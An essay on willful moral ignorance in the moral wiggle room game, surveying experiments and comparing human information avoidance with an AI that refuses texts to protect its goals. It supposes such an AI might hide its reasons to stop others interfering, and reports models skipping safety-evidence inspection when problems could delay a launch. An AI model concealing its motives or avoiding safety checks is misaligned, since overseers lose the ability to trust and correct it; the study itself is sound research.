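Nobody appears to have offered a language model the chance to refuse a text that would change its views, but researchers have offered thousands of people the chance to refuse a fact that would probably change what they do. Many refuse it. Researchers call this willful or strategic moral ignorance, which means avoiding easily available information about how one's choice affects others in order to have an excuse for choosing selfishly. Judith might do this when she buys cheap shirts. She knows a newspaper ran a report on the factory, but she doesn't read it because she suspects she would then feel obliged to pay more elsewhere. She also avoids the memoir because of what she would do after reading it, but her reasons in the two cases may differ.

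### The moral wiggle room game

Most of the evidence comes from a game that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang introduced in 2007. One person chooses between two options that pay both her and a stranger. There are two possible sets of payments, in dollars, and each is equally likely:

| | If their interests conflict | If their interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | chooser 6, stranger 1 | chooser 6, stranger 5 |
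| Option B | chooser 5, stranger 5 | chooser 5, stranger 1 |

The chooser knows that A pays her 6 and B pays her 5, but she doesn't know which column applies. She can find out for free by clicking a button. In the original experiment, 44% of choosers never clicked.

A chooser who doesn't click can be generous only by luck, because the stranger gets $3 on average from either option. She may as well take A, which pays her $6. Clicking is free, but if she then picks whichever option gives the stranger $5, she earns $5.50 on average, 50 cents less than if she always took A.

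Good's theorem implies that nobody whose preferences stay the same has a reason to avoid clicking. Suppose a dollar for the stranger is worth *k* dollars to the chooser. If she learns that their interests conflict, she will share by taking B when 5 + 5*k* is more than 6 + *k*, that is, when *k* is above one quarter. Taking A without looking is worth 6 + 3*k* to her, and looking and then sharing is worth 5.5 + 5*k*. Looking is better by 2*k* − 0.5, which is also positive when *k* is above one quarter. So anyone who would share if she knew has a reason to look. Anyone who wouldn't share will take A either way, so looking makes no difference to her.

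### How many people stay ignorant

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variants of this game. When people could avoid learning the consequences of their choices, 40% did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the researchers told people the consequences. Linh Vu gives the underlying rates in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Across 22 research projects, 55% of people chose altruistically when they knew the consequences from the start, compared with 39% when they could stay ignorant.

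Vu also reports that people who chose to look were 7 points more altruistic than people who had no choice about knowing. That means about 62% of those who looked shared. Of 100 people who can stay ignorant, 60 look, and about 37 of those share. If all 100 had known from the start, 55 would have shared, so about 18 of the 40 who didn't look would have shared if they had known. Only about two of them did. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from separate analyses and assumes that the people who looked would have behaved the same way if someone had told them.

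Vu takes the 7-point difference as evidence that some people want an excuse. If people stayed ignorant only because they were distracted, those who looked should have been no more altruistic than anyone else, so distraction can't be the only cause. But a mixture of distracted and openly selfish people would produce the same difference, because someone who would take the 6 whatever she learned needs neither the information nor an excuse. The 18 people who would have shared are harder to explain, because by the calculation above they had a reason to look.

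In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) looked at the 14 studies in the meta-analysis that used the original game and had usable figures. Of the 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant. The rate ranged from 16% to 73% and was above one third in 11 of the studies. Researchers have also found the behaviour in paper-and-pen and online versions, when the other party is a charity, and even when ignorance costs the chooser money.

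### What moves the rate

Some of the variation is consistent with people weighing the advantages and disadvantages of knowing. Grossman and Hua report that fewer people avoid the information when it is cheaper to get or when sharing costs less. More people avoid it when the selfish option is unlikely to hurt anyone and when they have to decide quickly.

The layout of the game also matters, though researchers understand less well why. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, people stayed ignorant most often when they had to click to learn the payments, less often when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and least often when they would see the payments unless they declined. In a later study by Grossman, Hua and others, about 70% stayed ignorant when the offer of information and the choice between A and B were on the same screen, but only about 30% did when they were on separate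 screens. Yet Grossman's earlier work found almost no difference between these two layouts.

People were also more likely to look after learning that most others had, according to Hua (2025) in *I Didn't Know Either*. Participants guessed how many people in a similar experiment had looked, and some then learned that 10%, 30% or 70% of those people had stayed ignorant. The effect came mainly from participants who had expected many others to stay ignorant and then learned that only 10% had. Most of those who expected others to look wanted the information anyway.

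Hua tested whether people excuse their own avoidance of the information by persuading themselves that everyone else avoids it too. Hua told some participants from the beginning that they would be making the choice, while the rest thought they were only predicting what others would do. Hua found no evidence that either group distorted its beliefs in this way.

According to Grossman and Hua, some moral cues didn't reduce ignorance, including describing the selfish option as corruption and trying to arouse empathy. Some groups rarely use ignorance as an excuse. In a Norwegian study where the money went to charity, only about 10% of participants stayed ignorant.

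### Why people don't look

The explanation researchers discuss most is self-image. People judge their own characters partly by what they do, much as an observer would. Someone who takes 6 knowing that the stranger gets 1 learns that she is willing to do that, but she learns much less about herself if she takes 6 without looking. By the rough figures above, nearly half of the people who don't look would share if they knew, so she can still believe that she would have shared too.

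One piece of evidence for this explanation is that people avoid the information even in double-blind versions of the game, where the experimenters can't connect a choice to a person. Hua's participants also knew that the stranger would never learn whether they had looked. Grossman and Hua add that people readily click to reveal information hidden by default when not knowing would no longer excuse a selfish choice, so laziness doesn't fully explain their ignorance. They also cite a large study by Catherine Molho and others, which found willful ignorance in many societies but no effect from the threat of being shamed by others.

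Some people may want an excuse to give to others as well as to themselves. Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber found in an experiment that ignorance can protect a selfish chooser from blame. In a market experiment by Ivan Soraperra and others, choosers could hire advisers who knew the consequences. Those who didn't want to know looked for advisers who would keep quiet, and having informed advisers available made little difference to how generous they were.

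There is also good evidence that inattention explains some of the avoidance. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler ran a control in which both payments went to the chooser, so the choice didn't affect a stranger. With the payments in the table above, a chooser would get 10.5 on average if she looked and 9 if she took A without looking, so she would have a financial reason to look and no moral reason to avoid the information. Exley and Kessler concluded that concerns about image explain some of the avoidance, but that inattention and other factors play a large part. Katharina Momsen and Markus Ohndorf have since argued that inattention can't explain all of it.

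So the 40% in the meta-analysis overstates the share of people who avoid the information on purpose, because it also includes people who didn't notice the button or didn't think about it, and people who would have been selfish in any case.

Outside the laboratory, getting the information usually takes more than pressing a button on a screen. Raphael Epperson and Andreas Gerster studied consumers in this setting in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*. According to Grossman and Hua, the study shows that willful ignorance hinders moral behaviour there too, and that giving people the information has potential as a remedy but also limits. The laboratory figures also suggest limits, since about 22 of the 40 people who didn't look would have kept the larger sum even if they had known.

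### Does knowing change people's values?

These people refuse free information because they at least partly foresee that it would change what they do. Judith does the same, and so would an AI acting on what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. Whether the cases are alike depends on how the information would affect the recipient.

One can reasonably argue that they are alike. Suppose a chooser's *k* is 0.2 before she looks, so a dollar for the stranger is worth 20 cents to her. Seeing that the stranger would get only a dollar makes the stranger more real to her and raises her *k* to 0.4, so she would share. But by her present values, taking A without looking is worth 6 + 3 × 0.2 = 6.6, while looking and then sharing is worth 5.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6.5. She should therefore refuse to look, for the same reason as the woman in Benkert and colleagues' model, who expects to care more about her father's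 health later and would therefore overreact to news about it.

That could be true of some choosers, but it doesn't fit the self-image explanation. A person content to value strangers at 20 cents on the dollar could look, take the 6 and think no worse of herself, so she wouldn't need an excuse. The people who need ignorance already believe that they ought to share if the stranger would otherwise get 1. They would learn from looking only that this belief applies, and they would then find it hard to ignore.

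The change also passes the test of whether the later self could explain it to the earlier one. A chooser who looked and then shared could say, "He would have got only a dollar." Her earlier self would have to accept that as a reason, which is why she didn't want to hear it. If the memoir made Judith love silence, she couldn't give her earlier self a reason like that.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting people lock in option A and then offering to show them the stranger's payment. People who only wanted to stop their later selves from sharing would no longer have a reason to avoid the information and might look out of curiosity, while people protecting their self-image would still rather not know.

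### How far the comparison with an AI goes

A goal-protecting AI would want to use the information if it could do so without being changed. The charity's agent would be willing to have a narrow program read the memoir and report whether the legal-aid office has secure funding. Someone who wants an excuse would not want such a service. If she were offered a program that checked the payments and picked whichever option gave the stranger $5, accepting would cost her 50 cents on average, and to avoid that she would have to decline openly. She wants her choice not to depend on the facts, whereas Judith and the agent want their choices to depend on the facts but not on new values.

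Their reasons also differ in whether stating them weakens them. Judith can say that she is leaving the memoir unread because it would turn her into someone who doesn't defend people, and her reason is still just as good. A chooser who says that she isn't clicking because she wants to keep the extra dollar without feeling selfish has spoiled her excuse, which worked only while she didn't examine it closely. People's own accounts of their ignorance are therefore hard to trust. An AI protecting its goals might also hide its reason, but it would do so to keep others from interfering rather than to deceive itself.

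Judith and the chooser would also respond to different assurances. Judith would read the memoir if she were sure that it wouldn't change her final goals. The same assurance about clicking wouldn't help the chooser, because her final goals are what would make her uncomfortable. She would be more interested in an assurance that she won't feel guilty.

Another difference is that the screen layout affects what people in the game choose. If the agent expected a text to divert the charity's whole budget for years, it shouldn't care whether the offer to read it came on the same screen as its other decisions. People in the game may be so easily swayed because they have only a dollar at stake, so their choices don't show that they would be equally careless about protecting something important.

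An AI could refuse knowledge to protect its goals without having a self-image, a sense of guilt or anyone to impress. So we can't use these experiments to estimate how often an AI would refuse.

### Not looking in order to stay generous

A few people avoid information for a reason closer to Judith's. Grossman and Hua cite experiments by Homayoon Moradi, and by Serhiy Kandul and Ilana Ritov, in which some participants avoided learning about payments so that they would act generously. These participants used ignorance as a form of precommitment, to protect a generous choice from a temptation they expected to feel.

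Suppose a colleague asks Judith to take on a case without a fee. By her present values, helping is worth 10. Taking the case means losing other work worth either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and she could find out which by reading the file before she answers. She thinks she ought to help either way, but she knows that if she saw that she would lose 8, she would find some reason to say no. If she agrees without reading the file, she expects 10 − 5 = 5. If she reads it first, she gets 8 when the loss is low and 0 when it is high, an average of 4, so she should agree without reading it.

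This has the same structure as her decision about the memoir, and she could again state her reason openly. She would be happy to learn the cost after committing herself, because it could no longer change her answer.

These participants resemble a dieter who keeps cake out of the house more than someone who is afraid of conversion, because the information they avoid would not replace their values. If Judith read the file and said no, she would probably still think that she ought to have helped, and she might be ashamed by the evening. The memoir would leave her with no such regret. An agent that never gave in to temptation would have no reason to avoid information as these participants do.

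It is also unclear how many people choose this kind of ignorance. Grossman and Hua call it rare and fragile, and say that small changes in framing or incentives often make it disappear. They cite Moradi's *Selfless Ignorance: Too Good to Be True* among the work suggesting that much apparent avoidance comes from inattention or short-sighted reasoning. Some generous people may also be thinking of their reputations. Grossman and Hua compare the behaviour to "cooperating without looking", an idea from Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak. A friend who helps you move house without asking how many stairs there are shows that you can rely on him, and he may benefit from your trust.

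### Running the game on language models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published results from running the moral wiggle room game on a language model, though there is a plan to do so. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, argues that a language model can help test the self-image explanation because it can reason about fairness without having a moral self-image to protect. If people avoid the information to protect their self-image, a model shouldn't avoid it.

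The plan has three main conditions. In the first, the model is shown all the payments. In the second, it can reveal the stranger's payment for free. In the third, all the payments go to the decision-maker, as in Exley and Kessler's control. Hua will also vary whether the instructions tell the model to maximise the decision-maker's payoff, follow widely accepted norms of fairness, or assume that observers will judge its decision. None of the instructions mention whether to reveal payments.

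Hua will count the model as exploiting moral wiggle room only if it reveals the payments less often when a stranger is affected than when nobody else is, and also chooses selfishly more often when the payments are hidden than when it can see them. A difference of 10 percentage points counts as meaningful. Hua will run each combination 40 times at first, and 80 times if the results are large or unclear. These are small samples for detecting a 10-point difference. If a model revealed the payments about half the time, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more in about 43% of comparisons between two sets of 40 runs.

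The results will be hard to interpret whether or not the models look. A model trained on many accounts of people's behaviour, including in this famous game, might reproduce their choice not to look without any motive of its own. A model that always looked might do so because its developers had trained it to be thorough. A model instructed to maximise the decision-maker's payoff has no reason to look, so its ignorance wouldn't be an excuse. The study's registry entry, which Hua last updated on 30 April 2026, lists it as in development, with an end date of 31 December.

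The nearest existing evidence is from Tafveez, whose models could inspect safety evidence before launching a product. In some versions, finding a problem would create a duty to fix it. People in the game seem to avoid such obligations, and if models do the same, the duty should make them inspect less. When inspection was free, adding the duty lowered the inspection rate only slightly, from 100% to 86% for o3 and to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When finding a problem might also delay or cancel the launch, o3's rate fell to 40%. When inspection was expensive, the duty raised the rate for two models, from 33% to 47% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.8. Tafveez suggests that the duty may have made inspection look like a required part of the procedure.

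The exception is o3. Tafveez took cases in which models had declined to inspect, removed the duty and asked again. o3 changed its decision in 64% of the selected cases, Sonnet in 8%, and GPT-5.5 in none of its 23. The duty may therefore sometimes deter o3, but the test used only cases where o3 had already declined, so they are not a fair sample of its decisions.

The classifier labelled none of the models' explanations as wanting an excuse, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The classifier labelled any explanation that compared costs and benefits as expected-value reasoning, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. The explanations also sometimes left out a factor that affected the decisions. In a set of borderline cases, presenting the evidence as a report that might exist, instead of as scattered records, changed between 48% and 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Between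 20% and 68% of the explanations mentioned how the evidence was presented.

Ignorance can be useful to a language model, as it can to a person who agrees to help without asking what it will require. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a model which knows a user's opinion can't faithfully work out what it would have decided without knowing it. The paper's remedy is to let the model consult a copy of itself that lacks the biasing fact. If Judith asked such a model to settle her dispute with a neighbour, it could put the question to a copy that didn't know which of the two was asking. The copy's ignorance would help the model meet a standard of fairness it is already supposed to apply. Knowing who was asking would bias the copy's verdict, but it wouldn't give the copy a new goal.
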